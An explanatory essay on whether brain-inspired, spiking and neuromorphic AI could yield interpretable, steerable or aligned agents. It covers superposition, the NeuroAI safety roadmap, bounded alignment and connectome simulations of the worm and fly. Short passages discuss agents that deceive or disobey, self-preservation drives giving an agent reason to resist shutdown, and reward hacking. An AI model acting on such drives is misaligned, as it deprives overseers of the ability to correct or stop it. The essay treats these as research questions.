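# Brain-inspired and neuromorphic AI as a route to interpretable, aligned agents: the arguments and the evidence

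## What is brain-inspired AI, and what would make it interpretable or aligned?

Brain-inspired AI borrows a principle of nervous systems, such as how neurons connect, signal or learn, without trying to reproduce a particular brain. Researchers usually contrast it with conventional networks, which are deep neural networks whose units pass continuous numbers to one another. Engineers train conventional networks by backpropagation, a method that works backwards from an error to calculate a small correction for every connection, and usually run them on graphics processors. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are conventional networks.

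Some researchers argue that machines closer to nervous systems would be easier to explain, easier to steer and cheaper to run, and some also argue that they would have better goals. These are four separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. The distinction between brain-inspired and conventional AI is also blurry, because conventional neural networks began as models of neurons.

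### Origins

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described the neuron as a switch. Their unit adds up its inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, it computes logical AND at a threshold of 2 and OR at a threshold of 1. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) dates the study of artificial neural networks from this work. The unit had no way to learn. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a learning mechanism in which the connection between two cells strengthens when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. Frank Rosenblatt followed in 1958 with networks that learn from feedback, and backpropagation later extended learning to networks of many layers.

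The mathematician Norbert Wiener named a neighbouring tradition in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, which treats control in animals and machines as one subject. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the gap between its present state and a target, then acts to shrink the gap. A thermostat works this way, and so does a body that keeps its temperature steady. Later work on set points and artificial drives grows out of that comparison. Wiener also described the alignment problem early, warning in a 1960 *Science* article that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure it is the one they actually want.

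The hardware came later, and a survey by Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) traces neuromorphic engineering to Carver Mead, who designed analog chips at the California Institute of Technology in the 1980s. Mead noticed that a transistor at very low voltage behaves rather like an ion channel in a nerve membrane, because the current through it grows exponentially with the voltage. A circuit of such transistors can therefore physically reproduce behavior that a digital computer has to calculate numerically. Misha Mahowald and Mead used the idea to build a silicon retina. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues, 2021) describes its commercial descendants, cameras whose pixels send a signal only when the brightness changes.

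### How close a copy?

"Brain-inspired" can mean anything from a vague analogy to an attempted replica, so it helps to ask what a given system has copied. The standard tool for this is the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which apply to anything that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to present-day AI. The computational level is the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level is the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate a solution. The implementation level is the physical machinery.

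Marr's example was a cash register. Its task is addition, which is why the order of the items does not affect the total. It might add in decimal columns with carries or in binary, using either gears or transistors, so knowing the task does not tell us which algorithm it uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, where a person would carry. Researchers worked out its method only in retrospect.

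Marr and Poggio's 1976 version of the scheme, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels and separated the choice of mechanisms from the hardware that realises them. Poggio recalled that an earlier version, from work on the fly's visual system, put the animal's behaviour at the top, and that Marr insisted on putting computation there instead. The change matters for AI because two systems can behave alike on every test so far and still be solving different problems.

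At the loose end of the range, engineers borrow a learning principle, such as temporal-difference learning. A system that uses it compares each prediction of future reward with the next one and learns from the difference, without waiting for the reward. Hassabis and colleagues trace the method to research on animal conditioning. Systems using it later played backgammon and Go at an expert level. Engineers also borrow active inference, a theory in which agents act to bring about preferred observations and reduce uncertainty. Both ideas belong to Marr's upper two levels.

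Borrowing a wiring pattern from the brain is somewhat more specific. Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition for years, filter small patches of an image and pool the results over successive layers. Their designers took the filtering and pooling from recordings of single cells in the mammalian visual cortex. This borrowing is algorithmic, and Hassabis and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, would copy the brain in little more detail than this. They treat biological plausibility as a guide and regard the brain's physical details as less relevant to building AI.

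Spiking neural networks also copy the way neurons signal. Their units accumulate input over time and send a brief all-or-nothing signal, called a spike, when the total crosses a threshold. Marr's scheme is harder to apply here, because a spike belongs to the implementation level in a brain but is part of the algorithm for a programmer who simulates it on a graphics processor.

Neuromorphic chips borrow features of nervous systems at the implementation level, chiefly by placing memory beside computation and, in many designs, by doing work only when a signal arrives. An ordinary computer keeps its memory and processor apart and moves data between them. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, give IBM's TrueNorth as an example of a chip that runs spiking networks trained elsewhere, while Intel's Loihi can also adjust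 connections on the chip. Whether such designs save energy on a given task has to be measured.

Direct simulation tries to reproduce the measured structure and activity of a particular nervous system. It is the closest copy of the brain, and strictly it falls outside brain-inspired AI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) places biophysically detailed whole-brain simulation on the implementation level. It places "embodied digital twins" across the implementation and algorithmic levels. Researchers fit these models to recordings of an animal's brain activity and behaviour, then run them in a virtual body. Even one cell involves a lot of detail. Patel and colleagues report that an artificial network needed five to eight hidden layers to imitate the input and output of a single pyramidal neuron, a common cell type in the cortex.

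### A spiking unit, worked by hand

The spiking unit that engineers use most is far simpler than that cell. In 1907 the physiologist Louis Lapicque stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg and timed how long the leg took to twitch under currents of different strength. He concluded that a nerve cell roughly resembles a circuit with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, through which the charge leaks away. The result is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. In discrete time its rule is

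V[t+1] = bV[t] + I

where V is the unit's stored voltage, b is the fraction of that voltage that survives one time step, and I is the weighted input that arrives during the step. When V passes a threshold the unit fires and V drops. Conventions for the drop differ: Eshraghian and colleagues subtract the threshold from V, whereas *Improving Liver Disease Diagnosis with SNNDeep* (2025), an application of spiking networks to medical data, sets V back to zero.

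Suppose b is 0.9, the threshold is 1, the input is a constant 0.3, and the unit starts at V = 0. After one step V is 0.3. After two it is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.57, after three it is 0.9 × 0.57 + 0.3 = 0.813, and after four it is 0.9 × 0.813 + 0.3 = 1.03, so the unit fires. If V then resets to zero, the unit fires every fourth step for as long as the input lasts. If the input is doubled to 0.6, it fires every second step, so the firing rate reflects the strength of the input. A constant input of 0.1 or less never produces a spike, because V levels off at I/(1 − b), which here is ten times the input.

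The leak also makes the unit sensitive to timing. If two pulses of 0.6 arrive three steps apart with no input in between, the first has decayed to 0.9³ × 0.6 ≈ 0.44 when the second arrives, so V reaches 1.04 and the unit fires. If they arrive four steps apart, V reaches only 0.99 and the unit doesn't fire.

A conventional unit has no such memory. The common rectified linear unit, or ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. An input of 0.3 produces an output of 0.3 at the first step, the fourth and the thousandth. Conventional networks can also carry information through time, but engineers have to add that ability separately, for instance with connections that loop back. Setting b to 0 in the spiking rule removes the memory and leaves roughly the switch of McCulloch and Pitts.

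### Explained, steered, aligned

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, quote a popular definition of interpretability as "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision". This definition is flawed, they point out, because a person can be satisfied by a wrong explanation. Much of what is called interpretability is post hoc explanation, an account of a decision that a person or tool produces afterwards, such as a map of the inputs that influenced it most. That account may not match what happened inside the system.

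Mechanistic interpretability is a stricter standard, because it requires explaining how a model's internal parts cause its output and testing that explanation by intervening on them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the goal as a full specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. One test is to copy an internal value from one run of the model into another and see whether the proposed explanation predicts the change in output. A cruder test is ablation, removing or replacing one component to see whether it causes the result. For example, when researchers removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the pyramidal neuron they were modelling, described above, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to imitate it, so most of the extra depth came from those receptors.

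Steerability is how reliably an outside intervention produces the intended change in behaviour, whether or not anyone understands the mechanism. Seet and colleagues, who call it controllability, give the example of activation steering, in which engineers add chosen numbers to a model's intermediate activations to shift its behaviour in a predictable direction. Deep brain stimulation is comparable, because it changes a patient's behaviour even though nobody yet fully understands the part of the brain being stimulated.

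A system is aligned to the extent that it pursues what the people it serves intend or value. Mineault and colleagues use the related term "specification", which they describe as wanting AI systems to "do what we mean, not what we say".

These four come apart easily. Imagine a bank that wants a program to lend to people who can repay. Its programmers write a rule that reads the applicant's postcode and refuses certain districts. Anyone can follow the mechanism and predict what any edit to the list will do, but no edit will make the program judge by income, because income never enters it. So the program is mechanistically interpretable, it is misaligned, and the bank cannot steer it where it wants to go. (The independence is not perfect. If the test of an explanation is an intervention, a good explanation brings at least some control with it.)

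Now suppose the bank buys a large network that has learned to infer the postcode from other details and relies on it heavily. A separate tool prints "low income" beside each refusal, a post hoc explanation that doesn't reflect how the network decided. Next, an engineer discovers that adding certain numbers to the activity of one layer makes the network stricter or more lenient by any amount she chooses. She doesn't know why this works, and her manager uses it to approve his friends. The network is now steerable, but it is neither understood nor aligned. Suppose the bank had instead bought a network that approves exactly the people who can repay, but that nobody can explain or adjust. That network would be aligned, but the bank's only evidence of this would be the repayment record. The amount of electricity a program uses is separate from whether it is understood, steerable or aligned.

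### Superposition

Mechanistic interpretability would be fairly easy if each unit in a network stood for one thing, but units often stand for several. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a unit that responds to pictures of both cats and cars, so ablating it affects both. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so each unit has to help represent several unrelated features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", and the number of dimensions is roughly the number of units in a layer.

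A single unit can store two features, p and q, as h = p − q if neither is ever negative. When only p is present, h equals p, and a ReLU on h recovers it. When only q is present, h equals −q, and a ReLU on −h recovers q. The scheme fails only when both are present and partly cancel, which hardly matters if both are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that as two features stored in one dimension become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A network can therefore hold information that a linear probe will miss.

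The current form of the idea comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so reading one picks up about 31% (the cosine of 72 degrees) of an active neighbour. Active features in the two farther directions give negative readings, which the ReLU sets to zero. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" how far these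 toy results generalise to real networks. The geometry suggests they might, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and a real layer has thousands.

Shi and colleagues distinguish "polysemantic" from "in superposition", terms that people often use interchangeably. If two features lie at right angles to each other and each is spread evenly over the same two units, both units respond to both features. The features still don't overlap, and a rotation recovers them exactly. Superposition is therefore only one possible cause of a polysemantic unit.

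The main remedy at present is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. It is hard to tell whether the method has worked. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose features had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. They accept that a feature explains behaviour only when someone has intervened on it and measured the change.

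Seet and colleagues think remedies applied after training will keep running into this obstacle. They expect superposition to arise when highly connected networks are trained with more to represent than they have room for, so they think the fix has to be in the architecture. This is one of the main reasons for looking to brains. But brains also have polysemantic neurons, and Sharkey and colleagues cite several neuroscience studies that found single cells responding to multiple kinds of features. They add that we don't understand the mechanisms by which people write text either. A system that copied the nervous system faithfully could therefore have the same problem.

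## Why might borrowing from brains make agents safer or easier to understand?

Superposition gives researchers a reason to want a different architecture, but not necessarily a brain-like one. Two broader arguments concern the brain itself. The first starts from the fact that people are highly intelligent and usually safe to be around. The second is that people understand one another well, and animals fairly well, so they might also understand a machine built like a brain.

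### The existence proof

The central argument of Mineault and colleagues is an existence proof, which establishes that something is possible by pointing to an example of it. It has three premises:

1. Humans combine general intelligence with abilities that matter for safety. They cope with situations unlike any they have met, explore the world fairly safely, work out what other people mean, and cooperate.
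2. These abilities depend on the brain's architecture and learning algorithms.
3. Researchers can discover which features of the brain are responsible and build them into machines.

Mineault and colleagues reach the fairly modest conclusion that studying the brain is a promising route to AI safety. Their existence proof, that people combine general intelligence with reasonable safety, couldn't support much more. It doesn't show that the brain's way of combining them is the only one or the easiest. Mineault and colleagues themselves note, when discussing detailed brain simulation, that aeroplanes fly without feathers.

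They divide safety into robustness, specification and assurance, following a framework that DeepMind introduced in 2018. An agent is robust if it responds safely to unexpected inputs, including those an attacker has designed, and if it can detect the limits of its knowledge. In their example of a failure, an image-recognition network correctly labels a photograph of a chihuahua, but after someone adds noise too faint for a person to see, it confidently labels the dog a microwave. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example.

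Specification, the category closest to alignment, includes interpreting ambiguous instructions sensibly and not exploiting loopholes in a reward. Assurance means people can check whether the system works as intended, by examining its internals or supervising its behavior, so it includes mechanistic interpretability. A robust system is not necessarily explainable, steerable or well-intentioned.

The roadmap's proposals fall under these headings as follows. "Simulation" marks proposals to reproduce a whole mind, which would affect all three areas at once. A loss function is the quantity that a learning system is trained to minimize.

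| Proposal | What researchers would do | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer the senses | Train a network to predict how an animal's neurons respond to sights or sounds, then work out what makes those responses robust | Robustness |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Adjust an existing system so that its internal activity looks more like recordings from people | Specification, robustness |
| Build an evolutionary curriculum | Train agents on tasks in roughly the order in which evolution met them | Specification |
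| Infer the brain's loss functions | Work out what the brain optimises and give machines the desirable parts | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Study artificial networks with tools developed for real neurons | Assurance |
| Develop better cognitive architectures | Build and check separate modules for abilities such as perception and memory, guided by human behaviour | Simulation, assurance |
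| Build embodied digital twins | Imitate an animal's brain activity and behaviour in a virtual body | Simulation |
| Build biophysically detailed models | Simulate neurons and their measured connections | Simulation |

The evolutionary curriculum is the least familiar of these. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who contributed that part of the roadmap, wants to eliminate what he calls "alien errors", mistakes that no person or animal would make. One image-recognition system labelled a cow standing on sand as a camel, because in its training photographs the background was a good clue to the animal. Animals evolved to pick out predators and prey from the background, so they rely on it much less. Zador would therefore train a network to track moving things against changing scenery before teaching it to label photographs.

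He illustrates the benefit with a search problem. Suppose that reaching a good design takes 20 yes-or-no choices, with no sign of success until the end. There are 2²⁰ possible paths, or about a million. Four waypoints would split the search into five stages of four choices each. Each stage has 2⁴ = 16 paths, so the whole search covers at most 5 × 16 = 80. The saving depends on someone knowing what the waypoints are and recognising when an agent has reached one, and the history of evolution gives only a rough order of events.

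### How well do the premises hold?

Humans are robust to adversarial examples partly by definition, because an adversarial example is a change that people don't notice. Machines are still vulnerable to such changes, and attackers can exploit this. Mineault and colleagues reported in 2024 that the most robust networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, had taken about as much computation to train as GPT-3.5 and still did worse than people. But human vision is both the standard for this test and the thing researchers propose to copy, so the human advantage may look more general than it is.

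Some human advantages have also shrunk without help from neuroscience. The roadmap argued that human-like inductive biases (built-in assumptions that guide learning) should help on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, because people did much better on it than language models. Later language models, such as OpenAI's o3, have scored far higher on the original version of ARC.

The link between safety and architecture is harder to assess, but convolutional networks offer a small test because their filtering and pooling are borrowed from the visual cortex. The ResNet-50 that mistook the chihuahua for a microwave is a convolutional network, so it had part of the visual cortex's wiring plan but still lacked this particular robustness. Whatever protects human vision must therefore lie in some other feature of the brain, in its training, or in both.

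Finding that feature may be difficult. One method is to train networks on different tasks and see whose internal activity best predicts recordings from real brains, in the hope that the best predictor shares the brain's loss function. Brain-Score, a benchmark for such comparisons, ranks many networks this way. Mineault and colleagues plotted its visual scores on nine datasets and found that they had been flat for six years. They suggest that the networks are too alike and that the scores are noisy and don't discriminate well between them. They also cite a study in which researchers recorded the brain activity of people who spoke only English as they listened to podcasts. A network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English predicted that activity equally well. Since the listeners' brains presumably weren't optimising German translation, a good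 match with brain data doesn't reveal what the brain is optimising, at least with the recordings and benchmarks now available.

Suppose researchers identified a promising mechanism and built it into an image network. To support the existence proof, they would have to compare it with a conventional network that had the same training data, a similar budget and the best existing defences. Mineault and colleagues complain that most of the studies they surveyed used an undefended network for comparison. The researchers would also need to test against attacks that the designers hadn't prepared for. Finally, they could ablate the borrowed mechanism, because any advantage that remained without it would have come from something else.

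### Are humans a safe model?

One objection is that humans aren't especially safe. They lie, wage war, favour their own families and political parties, and fall for manipulation. Mineault and colleagues accept most of this and say that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce its weaknesses along with its strengths. Copying an admirable person, such as Gandhi, wouldn't guarantee safety either, because a copied brain that received different inputs might turn out differently, just as identical twins can lead very different lives.

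They reply that engineers should copy selectively, keeping robust perception, cooperation and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want) and leaving out the known pitfalls. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, a plain-language version of the argument in The Transmitter, states that "We don't have to import brains wholesale."

This reply works only if the desirable properties can be separated from the rest, and the evidence on that is mixed. Some evidence from animals is encouraging. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, notes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate aggression, and others for parenting and sociability. He expects the same to be true of people. If so, an engineer might be able to copy one group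 and omit another.

The genome's small size is also encouraging. Zador estimates that listing every connection in a human brain could take 10¹⁵ bits, whereas the genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits. The genome therefore has room for less than a hundred-thousandth of the detail, and must hold general rules for wiring. Any innate part of human decency must fit in the genome too, perhaps as rules simple enough for someone to find and copy. But much of human decency isn't innate, and a simple rule can have complicated effects.

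Perception seems fairly easy to separate from motives, since a system can see well without having a conscience. Social abilities look harder to separate. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, helps a person comfort or negotiate with someone, but it also helps them judge which lies that person would believe. People also often cooperate most closely with their own side, sometimes against another, so an engineer who copied the ability to cooperate might copy the favouritism too.

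Selective copying also requires knowledge that neuroscientists don't yet have. The Transmitter concedes that many of the most relevant aspects of cognition are poorly understood. These include how people resist adversarial examples, balance competing rewards and simulate other minds to cooperate, which are roughly the abilities that selective copying is meant to reproduce.

Mineault and colleagues make a second argument, which doesn't require anyone to isolate a particular property. They suppose that only a small proportion of possible intelligent systems would be safe for people. Requiring a system to match recorded brain activity and control a body as well would rule out many candidates, and perhaps the remaining ones would be safer on average. They say that this premise needs careful examination, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 intelligent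 designs are safe. If the extra requirements leave 200 designs and 20 of those are safe, the proportion is still 10%. If 60 of the 200 are safe, it rises to 30%. The requirements therefore have to remove a larger share of the unsafe designs than of the safe ones, and being more like a human doesn't guarantee that.

It is also unclear whether a machine should have human values, even if it could. Mineault and colleagues suggest that humans and AI would do better in complementary roles, because species that compete for the same niche have often come into conflict.

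### The argument from familiarity

Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that no one can build a generally intelligent agent that is perfectly aligned, because the abilities that make an agent useful also make it risky. A robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would be worse than useless if it needed instructions at every step. It has to set its own sub-goals, improvise and keep learning, and an agent that can do all this can also deceive and disobey.

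Minai proposes a weaker standard called bounded alignment, by analogy with bounded rationality, the idea that real decision-makers settle for good enough. An agent meets this standard if almost everyone it affects finds its behaviour acceptable almost all of the time. Society already holds well-behaved people and trained animals to roughly the same standard. It may be too weak for machines, though, because Minai expects millions or even billions of these agents. If a million of them each took a thousand actions a day and 99.999% were acceptable, 10,000 actions a day would still be unacceptable.

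Minai argues for brain-like agents on the grounds that people understand creatures that share their needs and drives. When a bird flies away as we approach, or a bee stings someone who swats at it, we grasp the motive because we also flee from danger and fight back. An artificial agent might share almost none of our needs and drives. It needn't age, it could copy its own mind, and its senses might be unlike those of any animal. If engineers gave it an architecture, representations and drives more like an animal's, people could form a better theory of mind for it, and it could form a better one for them. Minai expects this mutual understanding to make the agent easier to teach and more corrigible, meaning more willing to accept correction.

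Minai also argues that designers should build in innate traits that limit misbehaviour or expose it early, and that ethical training should begin at the start. Companies now train a model on vast amounts of data and only then teach it to behave well, which he compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He would teach values in stages as the agent's abilities grow, much as children learn to avoid tantrums before they are capable of worse, and owners house-train a puppy while its choices are still simple. He admits that even values taught this deeply could fail under stress or bad influence, as they do in people.

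Zador's curriculum has some of the same appeal. He points out that dogs became good at reading human social cues because dogs and people are both social mammals and share circuits for emotion and social life. He hopes for a comparable "AI domestication". He also thinks people would reject a self-driving car that had a better safety record than human drivers but occasionally swerved bizarrely and ran over a child playing in a yard. Familiar mistakes are easier to anticipate and guard against. Someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths might still prefer the self-driving car.

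### Would a familiar design behave in familiar ways?

People can understand an agent's motives and still be in danger from it. Minai's examples of behaviour that people comprehend include a tiger stalking its prey, and people keep away from tigers because they understand that behaviour.

The drives themselves are a larger difficulty. Minai believes that any generally intelligent agent needs self-preservation, and that more specific drives, such as dominance-seeking, grow out of it. An agent with those drives would be easy to understand, but it would also have a familiar reason to resist being switched off. Engineers could leave out the drives they disliked, in line with Mineault and colleagues' general advice to copy the brain selectively. But every omission makes the agent less familiar, since nobody has met a person with ordinary social intelligence who feels no fear, hunger or fatigue.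 The two arguments for brain-like agents therefore conflict, because the existence proof works only if engineers copy selectively, while the familiarity argument gets stronger the more they copy.

Even a close copy of the brain's architecture would still differ from a person in body, upbringing and scale. Minai grants that artificial agents will differ from people in all of these, and notes that decades of research have given only limited insight into the minds of rats and chimpanzees, which are much closer to us than any machine. Mineault and colleagues raise a related worry that knowing people well might not help anyone predict a simulated person who thinks many times faster.

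Byrnes plays down the importance of the body. Christopher Nolan (1965–2009) became an author and poet despite lifelong quadriplegia, and Byrnes thinks engineers could supply whatever else matters about a body through a virtual one, or even simulated hormones. This is a reasonable answer to doubts that a machine without a body could be intelligent, but it is less helpful on whether the machine would want what people want. Nolan had a human brain and grew up among people, so he was far more like other people than any machine would be.

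Byrnes doesn't expect brain-like learning alone to give an AI human kindness. He expects a brain-like artificial general intelligence to learn from a reward function that its programmers write, and he thinks the wrong one would make it callously indifferent to human welfare. On this view, two agents with the same learning architecture could treat people in opposite ways.

*Bounded Alignment* is a position paper and reports no experiment, but its main claim is testable. Researchers could show people two equally capable agents, one brain-like and one conventional, and ask them to predict what each will do in new situations. They should score the accuracy of the predictions, not people's confidence in them, because an agent that merely seems human could make people overconfident. Some situations should give the agent something to gain by misleading its observers. Participants could then try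 to correct each agent's behaviour. Researchers could repeat the test after both agents had spent months learning on their own. If the brain-like agent's advantage disappeared, familiarity would be a poor basis for trusting it.

### Interpretability of an agent that keeps learning

Familiarity would help people predict an agent's behavior without explaining the mechanisms behind it, just as you can know a friend well without knowing how her neurons work. Some people hope that brain-like agents would also be easy to explain mechanistically, perhaps because their connections are more local. Byrnes had met several people who saw interpretability as a simple, complete solution for brain-like systems, and his 2026 revision includes a reply to them.

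The system he has in mind learns the way he thinks most of the human brain does, by building a huge model of the world from experience. Nobody writes or labels the entries in this model. He grants that people might be able to understand any given entry with enough time, but he raises four objections.

An agent's concepts could be hard to put into words. A charismatic salesperson, for example, uses thousands of learned rules of thumb about tone, timing and when to stop talking, and many of them are hard to describe. Some of an agent's concepts do seem likely to be like this, though a safety inspector may not need to understand all of them. Someone checking whether the salesperson is committing fraud can ignore most of the sales talk.

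The number of entries is a separate problem. Byrnes asks what people will do about millions of entries if understanding one requires careful scrutiny. If each entry took an hour, one person would need about 500 working years to get through a million. Automated tools could help a great deal, provided that someone can check them.

Byrnes's third objection is that the agent would keep learning while it ran. An explanation that was correct on Monday might be wrong by Friday, so people would have to keep pausing the agent to examine its changing beliefs and desires. This objection counts specifically against copying the brain, because a conventional language model can keep the same weights after training until its developer releases a new version, and an explanation of those weights stays true for that long. Minai considers lifelong learning essential to general intelligence, and he too expects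 mechanistic analysis to become infeasible for very large agents that learn continually.

Finally, a firm that keeps pausing its agent for inspection may lose to a less careful competitor that lets its own agent run at full speed. This problem applies to any safety check that takes time, not just to checks on brain-inspired agents. Rules that bound every firm would reduce the competitive pressure, as would checks that could run without pausing the agent.

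Byrnes expects interpretability to be useful as one part of a plan. But he calls it a red herring to ask whether a brain-like agent would be easier to interpret than a language model, since all four problems would remain either way. That goes a bit too far, because the size of the difference matters. If a more readable architecture let an automated tool explain an entry in one second, it could explain the million entries in less than twelve days. To answer Byrnes, researchers would have to show that such a tool could keep up with a learning agent, and that its explanations correctly predicted the effects of intervening on concepts the agent had just acquired.

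## How does borrowing a principle compare with simulating a nervous system?

Selective copying requires engineers to know which parts of the brain produce the behaviour they want, and they mostly don't. Direct simulation postpones that problem, because its builders copy everything they can measure and hope this includes whatever matters. They have got furthest with a worm and a fly. We can't learn much about human decency from either animal, but both are small enough to show what copying involves.

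### Building a direct simulation

Simulating a nervous system starts with mapping its wiring. Researchers chemically fix a dead animal's brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The corrections took about 33 person-years for the adult fruit fly's brain, according to Mineault and colleagues. The result is a connectome, a list of which neurons connect and through how many synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

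A connectome omits much of what determines how neurons behave, so modellers have to fill in the missing details. These include how quickly each neuron leaks charge, how strongly each synapse acts, and whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. Modellers can estimate whether a synapse excites or inhibits by using software that predicts, from images of the tissue, which chemical transmitter a neuron releases. For leak rates and synapse strengths, they often use the same standard values for every cell and synapse.

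Next, researchers compare the model's activity with recordings from living animals and adjust its settings if they have enough data, which they rarely do. By 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best attempts captured about half of the worm's neurons and 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain. Finally, the model needs a body, usually a simulated one, because an animal's movements change what it senses next.

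Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. They call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

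### A plan from 2018

In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) proposed simulating nervous systems directly as part of a plan for aligned AI. They start from the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that an agent's intelligence and goals can vary independently. They consider it a useful warning against assuming that every intelligent agent will resemble a person, but suggest that engineers could deliberately build intelligence and goals together, as evolution did.

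One part of the plan is to simulate a worm, then a fly, then a zebrafish, each with a body in a virtual world. AI researchers could then modify these models without keeping them biologically realistic. The other part is to base a machine's goals on mammalian emotion. Sarma and colleagues use the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's list of motivational systems that all mammals share: play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. On their account, human values build on these systems, first with elaborations such as gift-giving and group membership, then with the products of thousands of years of deliberation and culture. A machine that started with this structure would need fewer examples to learn what people value, so it should make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

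Sarma and colleagues would combine the two halves in safety tests on simulated animals. Reward hacking, in which an agent collects its reward without doing the intended task, looks rather like addiction. They would compare how prone different species are to it, then try adding modules to make a simulated animal less prone.

Researchers have since made progress on the first half of the plan. They have modeled particular zebrafish circuits, including the system that holds the eyes steady, where a model predicts neural activity. They are still proofreading whole-brain connectomes for the zebrafish. Work on artificial drives has been separate, mostly in agents that don't copy any animal. The worm and fly studies described below include neither the safety tests nor anything like Panksepp's systems, so they can't show whether the plan would produce good goals.

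### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Biologists published its connectome, or wiring diagram, in 1986, but no one has finished simulating the worm, which suggests that knowing the wiring is not enough.

OpenWorm, an open-science project launched in 2011, is the best-known attempt to simulate a worm's nervous system. It combines models of ion channels (the pores that let charge in and out of a cell), neurons, muscles and the body. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulated worm can perform basic crawling, but that following chemical gradients, seeking a preferred temperature and learning remain future goals. Signals in the model ran from the neurons to the body, with no sensory feedback. Its builders had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so they estimated the rest from related channels in other species.

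The worm's wiring diagram is a poor guide to where signals go. In 2023, a team led by Francesco Randi stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time, recorded the others, and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the anatomy predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act away from the synapse. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, one family of such chemicals, and the wiring diagram shows none of their effects.

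Later models do better on particular tasks. BAAIWorm, from 2024, reproduces the worm's zigzag movement and some simple sensory integration. Another group trained conventional networks on recordings from 284 worms and predicted neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead, but their networks have no senses or body and don't try to represent the worm's mechanisms. The main shortage in all these projects was data. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) ranks experimental data ahead of hardware and algorithms as the barrier to brain emulation generally.

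### The fly

The fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, yet simple models of its brain have predicted more. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the connectome of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, into a network of leaky integrate-and-fire units, with a second equation for how each input fades:

τₘ dv/dt = −v + g

τₛ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the cell's voltage above its resting level, g is its recent input, τₘ is 20 milliseconds and τₛ is 5 milliseconds. The threshold is 7 millivolts, and input has no effect on the cell for 2.2 milliseconds after each spike. A spike that arrives through n synapses adds n × 0.275 millivolts to g, or subtracts it if the sending neuron is inhibitory.

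In the model's equations, a single spike makes v peak about 9 milliseconds later, at roughly 0.16 of the jump in g. One spike can therefore fire a resting neuron only if it arrives through about 160 synapses, since 160 × 0.275 × 0.16 ≈ 7. Most connections are much weaker than that, so neurons usually have to spike together to make another one fire.

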